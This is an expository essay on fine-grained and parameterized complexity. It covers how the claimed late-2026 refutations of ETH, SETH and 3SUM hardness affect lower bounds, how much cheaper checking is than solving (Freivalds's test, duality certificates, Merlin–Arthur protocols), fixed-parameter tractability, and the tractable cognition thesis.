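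For lower bounds on exponential-time problems, Brunner and colleagues propose returning to Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt's 1990 Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH). Under SH, no algorithm solves satisfiability on inputs of length L in O(2^(L^(1−ε))) steps for any ε > 0. SH is compatible with both October algorithms, because n·log log n/√log n eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for every ε > 0. Most consequences of ETH also hold under SH with slightly smaller exponents. For example, ETH implied that finding a Hamiltonian cycle in a planar graph with n vertices takes at least 2^(c√n) steps for some constant c, while SH rules out running times of 2^(n^(1/2−ε)).

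This is a small loss in the theory, but SH implies very little about actual formulas. It would allow an algorithm that took 2^(n/(log₂ n)⁴) steps after reading its input, or about 80 steps for a million variables. SH also can't replace SETH as a source of quadratic lower bounds, because an algorithm that solved orthogonal vectors in N^1.5 steps would solve k-SAT in 2^(0.75n) steps, which SH permits.

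The conjecture that orthogonal vectors needs about N² steps is still open. The reduction runs from satisfiability to orthogonal vectors and not back, and Chukhin notes that the new satisfiability algorithms are not known to speed up orthogonal vectors. The conjecture may also keep part of its old support. Marek Cygan and colleagues proposed a version of SETH in which clauses can have any length and the running time may include a factor polynomial in the number of clauses, and Brunner and colleagues report that this version is still open. Since the reduction above works for clauses of any length, this version still implies a quadratic lower bound when the vectors are long. The argument for short vectors doesn't carry over, because no suitable replacement is known for the lemma that thins out the clauses.

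Some lower bounds need no hypothesis, but they apply only to restricted kinds of computation. Chukhin proves that circuits with a fixed number of layers need at least N^(2−ε) gates for orthogonal vectors whose length is a suitable power of log N. Such circuits also need exponentially many gates to decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, which a program can do by reading the string once, so a lower bound for these circuits may not hold for general programs. Similarly, 3SUM had a proven quadratic lower bound for algorithms that access the numbers only by testing sums of up to three of them, but the new algorithm isn't restricted in this way.

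Ko's bounds apply to any program on an ordinary computer, because they count only how often it reads or writes memory. In one of the problems, a program prepares a collection of n sets, receives the elements of another set one at a time, and then decides whether that set overlaps with a particular one in the collection. Ko proves that some insertion or the final answer takes on the order of (log n/log log n)² memory accesses. For n = 10^6, this is about 21 if the constant is 1. The conditional bounds that the 3SUM hypothesis once supported were powers of n.

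### Exponents without constants

Fine-grained complexity describes feasible computation better than the thesis does in one respect, because it supplies the exponent. If the constant is small, the exponent gives a first estimate of how large an input an agent can handle. The exponents of existing algorithms are also proven, so refuting a hardness conjecture does not affect them.

The other half of the programme, showing that nobody can do better, is much weaker than it looked. The main evidence for the hypotheses was that many people had tried and failed to refute them, and within weeks several have been refuted or seriously challenged. A weaker hypothesis, such as that 3SUM takes at least n^1.9 steps, would be enough for most programmers, and the October algorithm doesn't contradict it. But there is no particular reason to believe that bound, and weaker hypotheses have weaker consequences.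 A fine-grained reduction guarantees that a saving on one problem gives some saving on another, but the second saving can be smaller.

The refutations so far change almost nothing about feasibility. If the 82-year check of 720,000 entries were a 3SUM computation, reducing the steps from n² to n^1.9992 would save less than a year, even if the constant factor did not increase. Cutting the time per step from five milliseconds to five microseconds would leave the exponent at 2 but shorten the check to a month.

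## How much cheaper is checking than solving when both are polynomial?

Multiplying two n × n matrices by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, but a randomised test can check the result with a small multiple of n². Both running times are polynomial, so the Cobham–Edmonds thesis classes both tasks as feasible. The definition of NP doesn't distinguish them either, because it allows a verifier that is no faster than solving.

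The difference matters to anyone with less computing power than the supplier of the answer. Suppose a checker can do 10^7 multiplications a second and receives the product of two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices. Recomputing the product takes 10^12 multiplications, or almost 28 hours, while testing it takes about ten minutes.

### Freivalds's test

Rūsiņš Freivalds published the test in 1977. The checker has the matrices A and B and a claimed product C. In each round, she tosses a coin for every column to get a vector r of n zeros and ones. She computes Br, then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. If the two vectors differ in any round, she rejects C.

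A correct C passes every round. If C is wrong, the error matrix AB − C has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. The i-th entries of A(Br) and Cr differ by the sum of the errors in row i over the columns where r has a 1. If the coin for column j is flipped last, the other coins have already fixed the rest of this sum. Including or leaving out the nonzero error then gives two different totals, at most one of which is zero. A wrong C therefore passes a round with probability at most 1/2.

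For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the claimed product C has 51 instead of 50. With r = (0, 1), Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50), while Cr is (22, 51), so the checker finds the error. With r = (1, 0), both results are (19, 43), so she misses it. Two of the four possible vectors reveal the error.

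Multiplying an n × n matrix by a vector takes n² multiplications, and each round does this three times. For n = 10,000, twenty rounds take 6 × 10^9 multiplications, and a wrong product passes all twenty rounds with probability below one in a million. The actual number of multiplications is lower, because r contains only zeros and ones, so computing Br and Cr requires only additions.

The checker has to draw r after she receives C. In the example, a supplier who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C without being caught. For whole numbers, she could avoid randomness by using the fixed vector (1, x, x², …), with x a power of two much larger than any entry or possible error. Errors in a row could never cancel, because the one multiplied by the highest power of x would outweigh all the others combined. But each entry of Br would be a row of B written as one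 enormous number, and multiplying A by Br would amount to computing AB by the schoolbook method.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The gap depends on how fast we can multiply matrices. The matrix multiplication exponent ω is the smallest number such that, for every ρ above ω, O(n^ρ) arithmetic operations are enough to multiply two n × n matrices. It is at least 2, because the product has n² entries. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. For n × n matrices, applying his method repeatedly to blocks takes about n^2.81 multiplications. Later work had lowered the upper bound on ω to about 2.371 before October 2026, according to *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026).

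On 2 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof by an internal model that the matrix multiplication exponent ω is at most 9/4. Outside researchers have since reworked the proof in several preprints. In *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) extended the result from the complex numbers to every field, meaning every number system with the usual four operations. The original argument established the exponent without constructing an algorithm, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) made it explicit. These separate proofs make the upper bound fairly secure.

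The lower bound comes from a much newer preprint, published by OpenAI on 24 November 2026, which claims that ω is exactly 9/4. According to the news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц*, any arithmetic circuit that multiplies two n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions and subtractions aren't counted. The proof shows that a faster method would yield impossibly small circuits for testing whether lists contain repeated items.

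OpenAI's Lean formalization covers only circuits without division, while the preprint allows division. This omission may matter less than it seems, because Strassen proved in 1973 that, over infinite fields, divisions don't reduce the number of multiplications needed for problems of this kind. No independent review had been announced when the preprint appeared, and NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* describes the claim as unreviewed. Caution is reasonable, since OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts over a sign error, as Xataka notes. Those three had no Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

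If the claim holds, multiplying large enough matrices will always take more arithmetic than Freivalds's test. But at n = 10,000, n^2.25 is only 10 times n², and the claimed lower bound is 5 × 10^8 multiplications, fewer than the twenty rounds of the test take. The bound exceeds the number of multiplications in those rounds only when n is above 207 million.

The gap is wider in practice because the fastest known methods are unusable. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's October results, reports that the original 9/4 proof gives "no competitive finite matrix size". The practical alternatives to checking are the schoolbook method, which takes 10^12 multiplications, and Strassen's method, which takes about 1.7 × 10^11 at best.

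### Certificates that nothing better exists

Freivalds's test needs no certificate apart from the answer, but checking that a solution to an optimisation problem is optimal usually requires an additional certificate, because the solution alone doesn't show that no better one exists.

Suppose four applicants want four jobs, A, B, C and D. The first three are qualified only for A and B, and the fourth for B, C and D. Three applicants can get jobs if, for instance, the first takes A, the second takes B and the fourth takes C. Listing job A, job B and the fourth applicant is enough to show that four cannot. Every possible pairing involves at least one of these three, and no two pairs in a matching can share one, so no matching has more than three pairs.

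This is a bipartite graph, meaning its vertices form two groups and every edge joins one group to the other. The list is a vertex cover, a set of vertices that meets every edge. In any graph, if a matching and a vertex cover have the same size, that proves the matching is the largest possible and the cover the smallest. Dénes Kőnig showed in 1931 that bipartite graphs always have such a pair. Other graphs may lack one. For example, the largest matching in a triangle has one edge, but covering its edges takes two vertices, so Edmonds's general matching problem needs a more elaborate certificate.

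To check the certificate, a program marks the endpoints of each edge in the matching, rejects if any vertex is marked twice, and confirms that every edge of the graph touches the cover. With 10,000 vertices and a million edges, this takes little more than a million edge tests, compared with about 10^8 steps for the E√V matching method. In 2022 Li Chen and colleagues found an algorithm that takes E^(1+o(1)) steps, so the exponents for solving and checking are now almost the same. Their algorithm is still far more intricate than the check, which is a short loop that is easy to program.

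Linear programming has a similar certificate. Consider maximising 3x + 2y for nonnegative x and y, subject to x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 3 and x + 3y ≤ 9. The solution x = 3, y = 1 gives 11. Doubling the first constraint and adding the second gives 3x + 2y ≤ 11, so no solution can do better. The multipliers 2, 1 and 0 are called a dual solution. By the duality theorem, every linear program with an optimum has nonnegative multipliers that prove it in this way.

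The checker uses each coefficient of the linear program twice, once to test that the solution obeys the constraints and once to combine the constraints. With 1,000 variables and 1,000 constraints, this takes about 2 million multiplications. A textbook version of the simplex method may update a million numbers in each move and typically makes a few thousand moves, for a total of several billion operations.

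These counts treat each multiplication as one step, which underestimates the work of checking a solution exactly. Even when every number in the program is a single digit, an exact solution may consist of fractions whose numerators and denominators have more than 2,000 digits. Commercial solvers round instead, so the solutions and multipliers they return may violate some constraints slightly.

### Certificates for 3SUM and shortest paths

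A yes-answer to 3SUM is trivial to certify by pointing to three numbers that add up to zero. In 2016 Marco Carmosino and colleagues found a way to certify a no-answer in about n^1.5 steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, without going through all the combinations.

In the version with three lists of n integers, the claim is that no three numbers, one from each list, add up to zero. The supplier chooses a prime p and lists every triple whose sum is divisible by p, such as 2, 5 and 7 for p = 7. The checker confirms that each listed sum is divisible by p but isn't zero, and that no triple appears twice. She then counts how many triples have a sum divisible by p. If the count matches the length of the list, the list is complete. Any triple that added up to zero would be on it, because zero is divisible by every prime. Since every listed sum is nonzero, no such triple exists.

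The checker can count the triples without trying each one. For each input list, it tabulates how many numbers leave each remainder on division by p, then combines the tables with the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for multiplying polynomials. This takes about p steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The supplier also needs a prime for which few triples have to be listed. There are n³ triples, and a nonzero sum of polynomial size has only O(log n) prime divisors. Among the first n^1.5 primes, the average number of triples to list is therefore at most about n^1.5 · log n, and at least one prime requires no more than the average. Finding that prime may take the supplier a long time, but the checker doesn't have to repeat the search.

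For the all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP), Carmosino and colleagues gave a check that takes about n^((3+ω)/2) steps. With the old bound on ω the exponent was 2.69, and with ω ≤ 9/4 it is 2.625. However, these exponents rely on fast matrix multiplication algorithms that are impractical. With Strassen's method the exponent is 2.90, and with the schoolbook method it is 3, which is no faster than solving the problem.

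Carmosino and colleagues also proposed a nondeterministic version of SETH, called NSETH. *Why we couldn't prove SETH hardness of the Closest Vector Problem* (2022) states it in an equivalent form: for every ε > 0 there is a k such that no verifier can confirm in 2^((1−ε)n) steps that a k-SAT formula is unsatisfiable, whatever certificate it gets. NSETH helped explain why nobody had used SETH to prove that 3SUM is hard. A deterministic fine-grained reduction from satisfiability to 3SUM would turn the quick certificates for 3SUM into quick certificates of unsatisfiability, which NSETH rules out.

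### One random point for a whole batch

Ryan Williams showed in *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur* (2016) that certificates can be checked much faster if the checker uses randomness. Merlin is the traditional name for a powerful prover, and Arthur for the randomized checker, whose time is limited.

The central task is batch evaluation. Suppose Merlin claims to have computed a polynomial P at K different inputs, and each evaluation takes s steps. Repeating the work would take Arthur K · s steps. Instead, he labels the inputs with K different numbers and constructs a curve that passes through each input at its label. Along the curve, P becomes a polynomial R in one variable. If P has degree d, R has degree less than d · K. Merlin sends the coefficients of R.

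Arthur picks a random number, evaluates R there, and compares the result with P at the corresponding point on the curve. He computes P only once. Two different polynomials of degree below d · K agree at fewer than d · K numbers, so a false R almost certainly fails if Arthur picks from a much larger range. If R passes, he evaluates it at the labels to read off all K values. For a polynomial in v variables, all of this takes about K · (v + d) + s steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

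The method also certifies that a formula is unsatisfiable. Split its n variables into two halves. For each assignment to the first half, a polynomial counts the assignments to the second half that, together with it, satisfy the formula. There are 2^(n/2) counts, each a sum of 2^(n/2) terms, which makes 2^n terms in all. Arthur can check all the counts in about 2^(n/2) steps, times a polynomial factor, and the formula is unsatisfiable if every count is zero. For 60 variables, 2^(n/2) is about 10^9, while 2^n is about 10^18.

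### What the new solving algorithms changed

Shyan Akmal and colleagues designed randomised checks of this kind for 3SUM and APSP in 2022. The table compares the exponents of solving and checking, ignoring factors smaller than any fixed power of n. For checks without randomness, it gives the exponent for the answer that is harder to certify.

| Problem | Solving | Checking a certificate | Checking a certificate with randomness |
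|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | 1.9945 | 1.5 | 1 |
| APSP | 2.9945 | 2.625 | 2 |
| Orthogonal vectors | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The first two solving exponents come from *Thin matrix products up to D ≤ N^0.172 and lossless reductions* (Majdoddin, 2026). This October preprint was written with Anthropic's Claude models and mentions no independent review. It improves on the algorithms that Alman and Vassilevska Williams used earlier that month to refute the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses. The 3SUM refutation no longer depends on a single method, because *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 17 November 2026) presents a randomised algorithm of a different kind.

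The gaps have hardly narrowed. For a million numbers, n² is 10^12 and n^1.9945 is still 9.3 × 10^11, whereas n^1.5 is 10^9.

If correct, the k-SAT algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 26 October 2026 would refute NSETH as well as SETH, because any solving algorithm also serves as a verifier. The independent review of them has no reported outcome. The algorithms don't refute the corresponding hypothesis for clauses of any length, since Brunner and colleagues describe its deterministic version as open. If the review confirms the algorithms, solving k-SAT will take fewer steps than Williams's check on large enough inputs, though the constants that Dias and Lima extracted guarantee this only for absurdly large ones.

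The October results also removed some evidence that large gaps are unavoidable. *Consequences of APSP, triangle detection, and 3SUM hardness* (2020) showed that, under either the 3SUM hypothesis or SETH, some problems take almost n² steps to solve but have certificates of about log₂ n bits that can be checked in linear time. The orthogonal vectors conjecture, which is still open, supports the same conclusion. For the orthogonal vectors problem, the certificate is the position of one vector, and the checker compares that vector with every vector in the other list.

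Unconditional results are much weaker. In 1983 Wolfgang Paul, Nicholas Pippenger, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved that some problem has a linear-time verifier but no linear-time algorithm on Turing machines with several tapes. Their proof leaves open whether slightly more than linear time is enough to solve it. OpenAI's lower bound for matrix multiplication, if correct, would establish a gap between n² for checking a product and n^2.25 for computing it, at least for arithmetic circuits.

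### Where checking is not much cheaper

A checker who must be certain generally has to read the whole input. If she skips one entry of a claimed matrix product C, she will accept a C that is wrong only there. For 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, she must read 3 × 10^8 numbers across the two matrices and C. If she skips one edge when checking a vertex cover, that edge might allow a larger matching. The exceptions are claims that something exists, such as three numbers that sum to zero, where she needs to read only the positions listed in the certificate.

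A small change to a problem can also remove the fast check. The (min, +)-product of two matrices replaces multiplication with addition, and addition with taking the minimum. If A lists the distances from some towns to some stations, and B the distances from the stations to other towns, the product lists the shortest distance between each pair of towns with one stop. If the solver names the best station for each pair, a checker can confirm in about n² steps that routes of the claimed lengths exist. But she also has to rule out shorter routes. A random combination of entries exposes errors in Freivalds's test, but it doesn't expose a missed route here because taking a minimum can hide the error. Without a certificate, checking a (min, +)-product is as hard as APSP, in the sense that a truly subcubic algorithm for either gives one for the other. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that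 both problems now have truly subcubic algorithms.

For orthogonal vectors, a checker can confirm a yes-answer by comparing a single pair of vectors. A certificate doesn't help much with a no-answer unless she accepts a small chance of error. To be certain, she has no general method much faster than comparing all the pairs. According to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, the best known deterministic checks are no better than the known solving algorithms.

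## Does parameterized complexity describe feasible checking better?

All the running times so far depend only on n, the size of the input. Parameterized complexity, which Rodney Downey and Michael Fellows developed in the 1990s, adds a parameter k, which measures some other feature of the input, such as the size of the solution being sought. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in at most f(k)·n^c steps, where f can be any computable function and c does not depend on k. FPT is the class of these problems.

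The definition excludes running times such as n^k, where the parameter is the exponent of the input size. For n = 10,000 and k = 5, 2^k·n is 320,000 and n^k is 10^20. The Cobham–Edmonds thesis doesn't separate the two, because both are polynomial in n for every fixed k.

### Covering a graph with twenty vertices

Suppose a graph has 10,000 vertices and 100,000 edges, and we want to know whether it has a vertex cover of at most 20 vertices. There are about 4 × 10^61 sets of 20 vertices, so testing them all is infeasible.

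Branching is much faster. The algorithm picks any uncovered edge. At least one of the edge's two ends must be in the cover, so the algorithm tries each in turn and continues from there. Every choice uses up one of the 20 places, so there are at most 2^20 sequences, or about a million. Finding an uncovered edge takes up to 100,000 steps, so the total is about 10^11 steps, or a few minutes on a computer that performs 10^9 steps a second. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* gives this algorithm's running time as 2^k·n^O(1), the form the definition requires.

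A rule due to Samuel Buss shrinks the graph before the search begins. Any vertex with more than 20 edges must be in the cover, because otherwise all its neighbours would have to be, and there are more than 20 of them. The rule puts that vertex in the cover, deletes its edges, lowers the budget to 19, and repeats with the new budget. When the rule no longer applies, each vertex has at most k edges, where k is the remaining budget. Since k vertices can then cover at most k² edges, no cover fits the budget if more than k² edges are left. Otherwise, at most 400 edges remain, whatever the size of the original graph. This kind of shrinking is called kernelization, and the graph that remains is the kernel.

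In this example the kernel is even smaller. Nine vertices can cover at most 89,955 of the 100,000 edges, so if a cover of 20 exists, the rule must have forced at least ten vertices into it. At most ten more vertices can then be added, and at most 100 edges remain to be covered. Branching on these edges takes about 100,000 steps.

A person could check a proposed cover against 400 edges in under an hour. For a no-answer, a supplier can always point to at most 401 edges of the original graph that already have no cover of 20 vertices. These consist of enough edges at each forced vertex to show that it was forced, plus the kernel or, if the kernel is too large, just enough of its edges to exceed the limit. If the kernel is too large, the checker only has to count edges. Otherwise, she may have to follow up to a million branches, which would take twelve days of nonstop work at one branch a second.

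Every problem in FPT has a kernel. If n is at least f(k), the algorithm's running time of f(k)·n^c is at most n^(c+1), so it solves the problem in polynomial time. If n is below f(k), the input is already a kernel because its size is bounded by f(k). But a kernel of size f(k) is useful to a person only when f(k) is small, closer to 400 than to 2^20.

### Naming a few items

A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another. Nobody knows an algorithm that finds a clique of k vertices in f(k)·n^c steps, although such algorithms exist for vertex cover. Known algorithms for clique reduce the exponent in n^k only by a constant factor.

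W[1] is the class of problems that fixed-parameter reductions can translate into the clique problem. Such a reduction takes f(k)·n^c steps, and the new parameter depends only on the old one. The field's central assumption is that FPT differs from W[1], which means that the clique problem is not fixed-parameter tractable. The lecture slides *Lower bounds for parameterized problems* explain that P ≠ NP is too weak a foundation for the theory. They call the assumption about cliques the "Engineers' Hypothesis". The "Theorists' Hypothesis" is that no algorithm can decide in f(k)·n^c steps whether a machine that may choose between several moves at each step has some sequence of k moves that makes it stop.

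Checking a proposed clique of 20 vertices is still easy. It takes 14 bits to identify one of the graph's 10,000 vertices, so the certificate has 280 bits, and the checker looks up 190 pairs of vertices. A certificate for a three-colouring of the same graph has 20,000 bits, two for each vertex.

A problem belongs to the class W[P] if its yes-answers have certificates of at most h(k)·log₂ n bits, for some computable function h, and a verifier can check them in f(k)·n^c steps. The certificate typically lists k items from the input. Trying every certificate takes about n^(h(k)) runs of the verifier, so for each fixed k the problem is in P.

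This definition reflects what a person can read better than the definition of NP does, since NP allows a certificate of any polynomial length. But it limits only how much of a certificate the verifier has to read. One problem in W[P] is to decide whether a Boolean circuit outputs "true" for some input with exactly k ones. The certificate lists the positions of the k ones, and the verifier may have to evaluate a million gates to check it.

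W[1] is stricter in this respect. Yijia Chen, Jörg Flum and Martin Grohe showed in 2005 that it consists of the problems for which a machine can first prepare the input in f(k)·n^c steps, without seeing the certificate, and then check the certificate in a number of steps that depends only on k. For cliques, the machine prepares the input by arranging the edges in a table. A computer could build the table, and a person who trusts it could then check a 20-vertex clique with 190 lookups.

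### Claims with "every" and "some"

Many claims that people want to check are about a whole data set, such as a record of which of 10,000 people know one another. Each "every" or "some" in a claim is a quantifier, and the obvious program handles each quantifier with a loop over all the people. With n people and q nested quantifiers, it tries n^q combinations. For 10,000 people, at 10^9 combinations a second, two quantifiers take a tenth of a second, three take 17 minutes, four take almost four months, and five take more than 3,000 years.

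A certificate can remove the loops for "some", because whoever supplies it can name the person in question. If an "every" comes before the "some", the supplier has to name someone for each case.

| Claim | Combinations without a certificate | Names in the certificate | Lookups to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some person knows everyone else | 10^8 | 1 | about 10^4 |
| Every person knows somebody | 10^8 | 10^4 | 10^4 |
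| Every two people have an acquaintance in common | 10^12 | about 5 × 10^7 | about 10^8 |
| Some twenty people all know one another | 10^80 | 20 | 190 |

The last claim has by far the most quantifiers but takes the least work to check, because none of them is an "every". Given a certificate, the work of checking a claim grows like n^u, where u is the number of times the claim uses "every". Refuting a claim swaps the roles of "every" and "some". One person who knows nobody refutes the second claim, though confirming that he knows nobody still takes 9,999 lookups.

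A claim's length matters much less. Checking a list of 1,000 statements about named people takes 1,000 lookups, while the third claim can be stated in eight words.

Even without a certificate, the difficulty of checking a claim depends on how its quantified variables are linked. Suppose the claim is that, in a group of 10,000 people, a rumour could pass from Alice to Bob through 18 others, each of whom knows the next, with repeats allowed. Brute force tries 10^72 combinations. A better program marks everyone who knows Alice, then everyone who knows someone marked in the previous round, for 19 rounds in total. With 100,000 acquaintances in the data, this takes about two million lookups. The method works because the claim only requires neighbours in the chain to know each other. A clique requires every pair to know each other, and no similar shortcut is known for finding one.

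### When f(k) is a tower of exponentials

A problem can be fixed-parameter tractable even when f(k) is too large for any computer to handle. The best-known example is a theorem that Bruno Courcelle published in 1990. It covers every claim about a graph that can be stated using "every" and "some" for vertices, edges, and sets of them, such as the claim that the graph has a three-colouring. Courcelle showed that an algorithm can test any such claim on graphs of treewidth at most t in f·n steps, where f depends only on the claim and on t.

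The general construction makes f a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the number of alternations between "every" and "some" in the claim. Markus Frick and Martin Grohe proved in 2004 that, unless P = NP, no algorithm that handles all such claims can keep f within a tower of fixed height, even on trees.

The usual reply is that nobody needs to run the general algorithm. Courcelle's theorem is useful for showing that a fast algorithm exists, much like the minor tests of Robertson and Seymour, and a programmer then designs a better one. To test for a three-colouring, for example, a program can use a tree decomposition, which arranges small overlapping groups of vertices, called bags, in a tree. Both ends of every edge share some bag, and the bags that contain a given vertex are connected in the tree. The treewidth is the smallest possible size of the largest bag, minus one. The program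 lists the colourings of each bag and keeps those that extend to the bags below it. With treewidth 10, each bag has at most 3^11 = 177,147 colourings, so 10,000 bags require fewer than 2 × 10^9 table entries.

This reply doesn't work for every problem. One problem starts with a table of distinct records with yes/no entries and asks for p columns that still distinguish all the records. Checking a proposed set of columns is easy, because p columns can distinguish at most 2^p records, and sorting the records by those columns reveals any duplicates. But Molter shows that, if FPT differs from W[1], finding the columns essentially takes doubly exponential time in p. No algorithm has a running time whose exponent eventually falls below every fixed fraction of 2^p, at least if one can compute how large p must be for each fraction. For p = 10, 2^(2^p) steps is a number with more than 300 digits, while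 the checker sorts at most 1,024 records of 10 entries each.

### Choosing the parameter afterwards

Every solvable problem is fixed-parameter tractable for some choice of parameter. If k is the number of vertices, exhaustive search for a three-colouring takes about 3^k·n² steps, so three-colouring is fixed-parameter tractable in k. In practice, an analyst who sees a program finish quickly on a large input can usually find some feature of the input that was small and call it the explanation. Many proposed explanations for why satisfiability solvers succeed are of this kind.

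The objection has little force when the question specifies the parameter, as when it asks for a vertex cover of 20 vertices. The theory can also show that a parameter doesn't help. Colouring a graph is NP-complete even with three colours, so using the number of colours as the parameter cannot make the problem fixed-parameter tractable unless P = NP. But for features such as treewidth, a useful prediction requires measuring the parameter before running the algorithm, and finding the exact treewidth of a graph is NP-hard.

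Checking has an advantage here because the supplier can measure the parameter and include the evidence in the certificate. If she supplies a tree decomposition of width 10, the checker confirms that its bags satisfy the conditions above and then knows roughly how long the colouring test will take. The test also confirms no-answers, so for graphs of small treewidth the decomposition serves as a certificate for them, which the definition of NP doesn't guarantee.

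However, a large parameter doesn't show that an instance is hard. A 100 × 100 grid has treewidth 100, and there are more than 10^48 ways to assign three colours to a bag of 101 vertices in a tree decomposition. Yet alternating two colours, as on a chessboard, gives a proper colouring of the grid.

### If ETH falls

The refutations of ETH claimed on 26 October 2026 first affect the lower bounds on f(k). No outcome of their independent review has been reported. ETH implies that no algorithm finds a vertex cover in 2^(o(k))·n^O(1) steps, where o(k) is any exponent that grows more slowly than k, so under ETH branching is optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent. The Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), the weaker replacement that Brunner and colleagues propose, excludes only running times such as 2^(k^0.99)·n^O(1). It is too weak to separate exponents that differ by a logarithmic factor, such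 as k and k·log k.

If the claimed 3-SAT algorithms are correct, some new parameterized algorithms follow directly. For example, *Cluster Editing* asks whether adding or deleting at most k edges can turn a graph into separate cliques, which is useful for sorting noisy data into groups. For more than a decade, the best algorithm took about 1.62^k steps plus a polynomial in n. In *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time*, Firbas and Sorge (2026) break each instance into sparser ones that translate into short 3-SAT formulas. Solving these with the claimed algorithms would make the exponent grow more slowly than k. The gain would be small at k = 20, where 1.62^k is only about 15,500.

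The effect doesn't extend to every problem with an exponential running time. In *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times*, Gaspers (2026) explains why it doesn't seem to apply to problems that require a connected solution. A natural formula for connectedness makes each vertex point to a parent in a tree, and each pointer takes about log n bits. The formula therefore has on the order of n·log n variables, and the extra logarithm cancels the gain.

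Other lower bounds still hold under SH. The lecture notes *Exact Algorithms* use ETH to show that covering all the edges of a graph with k cliques takes doubly exponential time in k. The proof turns a formula with n variables into a graph with k proportional to log n, so an algorithm that took 2^(2^o(k)) steps would decide 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, which SH also excludes. Confidence in these bounds depends on how plausible SH is, and *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) says it is still open to debate among theorists whether an equivalent hypothesis, Weak ETH, is reasonable.

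### Whether FPT still differs from W[1]

Chen, Eickmeyer and Flum recall in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Parameterized Clique Problem* that ETH implies that FPT differs from W[1]. The converse is not known, so refuting ETH would not refute the assumption about cliques.

The claimed algorithms would, however, make every problem in M[1], a class between FPT and W[1], fixed-parameter tractable. Consider 3-SAT formulas with k·log₂ n variables, where n is the length of the input. Trying all assignments takes n^k steps. If an algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables, then for each k, once there are enough variables, the exponent is less than 1/k of their number, which is log₂ n. The algorithm then takes at most about n steps. With fewer variables, the running time depends only on k. This problem would therefore be fixed-parameter tractable, and so would the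 rest of M[1].

The clique problem can also be written as a formula with only 280 variables, for 20 names of 14 bits each, but the new algorithms need clauses of bounded length, and these clauses get longer as the names do. For every two names in the list, the formula has to forbid each pair of vertices that are not joined. In the graph with 100,000 edges, this makes about 19 billion clauses of 28 conditions each. Splitting them into short clauses would add almost 500 billion variables and remove the advantage of having only 280.

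Molter starts instead from the assumption that FPT differs from W[1] and recovers many of the old bounds. The new assumption still implies that three-colouring takes exponential time in the treewidth, so the table of 3^11 colourings per bag is close to the best possible form. It also implies that satisfiability with clauses of any length has no algorithm of the kind now claimed for 3-SAT, again provided that one can calculate where each saving begins. For cliques it gives a weaker bound than ETH, which excluded algorithms that take f(k)·n^(o(k)) steps. The new assumption by itself does not rule out an algorithm that takes n^√k steps.

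Stefan Szeider has proposed a stronger hypothesis that would restore the older bound for cliques. It states that in a graph whose vertices form a k × k grid, finding a clique with one vertex from each row takes about k^k steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. Brunner and colleagues also cite a November 2026 preprint by Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir with a faster algorithm for k-clique, and mention no independent review of it. They report that on Szeider's grids the algorithm improves only the constant in the exponent, so his hypothesis is unaffected.

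The claimed refutations of ETH do not contradict the new assumption, but they weaken the evidence for it. ETH implies the assumption, and most researchers believed ETH. If the review confirms the refutations, the main remaining evidence is that decades of work have produced no fixed-parameter algorithm for cliques, and a similar record of failure had supported ETH. Refuting the new assumption would take a larger advance, since every known clique algorithm still has an exponent that grows in proportion to k.

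## How much can a person check?

Psychologists have a counterpart to the Cobham–Edmonds thesis. A theory of a mental capacity, such as understanding a sentence or recognising a face, usually describes a function from inputs to outputs, which people compute within seconds using a finite brain. Marcello Frixione argued in 2001 that such a theory is credible only if some algorithm computes the function in polynomial time. Van Rooij (2008), in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, calls this the P-Cognition thesis. She proposes replacing polynomial time with fixed-parameter tractability, which requires running time to grow polynomially with input size but lets it grow faster with certain parameters of the input.

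### Is human thinking polynomial?

Suppose a theory claims that a host with 40 acquaintances, some of whom quarrel, finds the best guest list by considering every possible list. There are 2^40 lists, so at a thousand lists a second this would take 35 years. The brain works in parallel, but even if 10^11 neurons each considered a thousand lists a second, a host with about 77 acquaintances would still need 35 years.

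The P-Cognition thesis therefore lets psychologists reject some theories before running any experiment. It would rule out many, including the general forms of influential models of planning, analogy and belief revision, which are all NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

Van Rooij objects that this is too restrictive, because it could eliminate theories that are true. If only five pairs of acquaintances quarrel, and no one is in two quarrels, the host can invite everybody else and consider the 2^5 = 32 ways of choosing one person from each pair. This works however many acquaintances there are. Finding the largest group without a quarrel is NP-hard in general, but people may be good at it because they meet only cases with few quarrels. In *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, van Rooij, Evans and colleagues look for restrictions of this kind in a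 theory of how people draw analogies.

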